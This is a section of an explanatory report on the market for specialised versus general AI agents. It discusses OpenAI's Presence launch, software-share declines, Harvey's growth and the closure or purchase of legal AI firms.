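On 22 July 2026 OpenAI launched Presence, a product for deploying agents in large companies. The launch moves a general supplier into the specialists' market commercially, but the product is quite specialised. OpenAI's announcement (2026) explains that each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims, and that the agent gets only the knowledge and system access the job requires. The customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

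Customers also couldn't set up Presence themselves at launch. OpenAI's engineers and selected outside firms lead the deployments, connecting systems, writing policies and testing the agent. This work adds a large fixed cost, so the break-even rule would suggest selling Presence mainly for work with many similar tasks. On its help page, OpenAI recommends Presence for high-scale, repeatable workflows and says it prices each deployment separately.

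Presence is evidence that a customer may not need a specialised model or vendor to get a specialised agent. It is also evidence that OpenAI didn't think a general model with access to a company's documentation would be enough for this kind of work. Some of the fixed cost may fall over time, because Codex reads records of the agent's work and proposes updates for people to test and approve. On OpenAI's own phone line, this process cut transfers to human staff by 15 percentage points in ten days.

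That phone line now resolves 75% of incoming issues without a person. The figure is close to Intercom's for Apex, but the two companies' customers have different problems, so the comparison means very little. The outside customers OpenAI named at launch were still at an early stage. SoftBank was testing Presence, and the bank BBVA and the insurer IAG were exploring it.

### The fall in software shares

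ServiceNow's shares fell 6.5% on the day of the launch, after a report about OpenAI's plans, Kahn writes. Other software companies' shares fell further, with HubSpot down more than 12% and Atlassian nearly 12%, according to the 腾讯科技 commentary. Investors were also worried about oil prices and inflation that day, but The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost only 0.14%, so general market trouble can't explain falls of that size in software.

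The decline began before Presence, though. A fund that tracks software shares had dropped more than 27% for the year by 9 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026), because investors feared that AI products would reduce demand for existing software. But in February, the investment manager Paul Wick told S&P Global that there was no real sign of corporations replacing large software vendors with programs they had built themselves using AI.

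Investors' mood could also reverse within hours. After trading closed on 22 July, ServiceNow reported that its quarterly subscription revenue had grown 24.5% from a year earlier, and its shares rose by as much as 7%. Later that summer, Salesforce's shares rose as much as 14% after it reported strong growth in its AI business, then fell about 4% on 8 September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经, *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量*, 2026).

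These movements measure what investors expect companies to earn. They are also only indirect evidence about vertical agents, because ServiceNow, Salesforce and Atlassian mostly sell software that people and agents use to store records and organise work. A general agent might still need that software even if it replaced every vertical agent.

### Harvey's growth

Harvey is the best commercial evidence for specialised products. Investors valued it at $8 billion in December 2025 and $11 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). Harvey (2026) announced that it raised another $550 million in September at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Stanciuc reports that Harvey went from 1,300 customer organisations in March to more than 3,000, and that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions)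 roughly doubled to over $400 million.

This happened while general models were improving quickly, which counts against the prediction that each release would leave companies that serve one field with less to sell. It is weak evidence for specialised models, because Harvey had 1,300 customers before it trained one. Those customers were paying partly for service, including engineers who work with them, much as OpenAI's engineers do for Presence.

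Harvey's revenue is roughly $133,000 a year per customer. For a firm that buys an agent instead of building one, the fixed cost in the break-even rule is the extra price of the specialist's subscription. If a successful legal task is worth $500 and Harvey succeeds 5 percentage points more often than a general agent, the firm would need about 5,300 tasks a year to justify the full $133,000, or fewer after subtracting the general agent's cost. Nobody has published the real success gap, but the example shows why law can support specialists with far fewer tasks than freight booking. A large firm could plausibly have that many tasks, but a firm with ten lawyers probably couldn't, though it would also pay much less than the average.

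The valuation is a weaker kind of evidence. At about 39 times revenue, investors are paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet.

### Specialists that closed or were bought

Other legal companies have closed or been bought, but not because a general agent did their job better. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, which created CoCounsel, in 2023. CoCounsel survived as a product, and its new owner has two valuable legal databases. ROSS Intelligence, which sold AI for legal research, stopped operating in January 2021, well before ChatGPT came out. It blamed the burden of a lawsuit from Thomson Reuters, which accused it of copying material from Westlaw.

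In September, Harvey acquired Guardrails AI, which worked on security for AI agents in general. A company specialising in one field bought a supplier that served many, which is the opposite of what we would expect if general agents were replacing specialised ones.

The 腾讯科技 commentary predicts that some vertical-agent companies will leave the market from the second half of 2026, particularly those with little more than prompts, simple workflows and attractive packaging. It also predicts that private knowledge from fields such as chipmaking and medicine will keep its value. Small companies that close quietly are easy to miss, so the well-known cases don't show how many specialist companies have already failed.

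### Why sales don't measure ability

A company can keep selling an inferior agent for years. When ServiceNow reported its July results, its customers had signed contracts for $13.2 billion of revenue over the next 12 months. Most of that money should arrive even if a competitor releases a better product. An established vendor also has salespeople, a place on its customers' lists of approved suppliers, connections to their systems and sometimes exclusive data, such as Westlaw's. A law firm may prefer a supplier it trusts with confidential documents to one whose agent scores a few points higher.

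These advantages can matter more when the agents are similar. The investment-research company Sacra concludes that general models now match or beat specialised legal models on standard benchmarks, and that this forces legal AI companies to compete on workflow and integration with customers' existing systems. If so, Harvey's growth may partly reflect how well it sells and installs its product. Those strengths are still a reason for a separate product to exist, but they don't show that it completes more legal tasks than a general agent.

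Falling revenue can be just as misleading, because many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product. 第一财经 cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, largely because fewer people will operate the software directly. If the freight company's general agent lets 50 clerks do the work of 500, the company will buy a tenth as many licences for its booking software, even though every booking still goes through that software.
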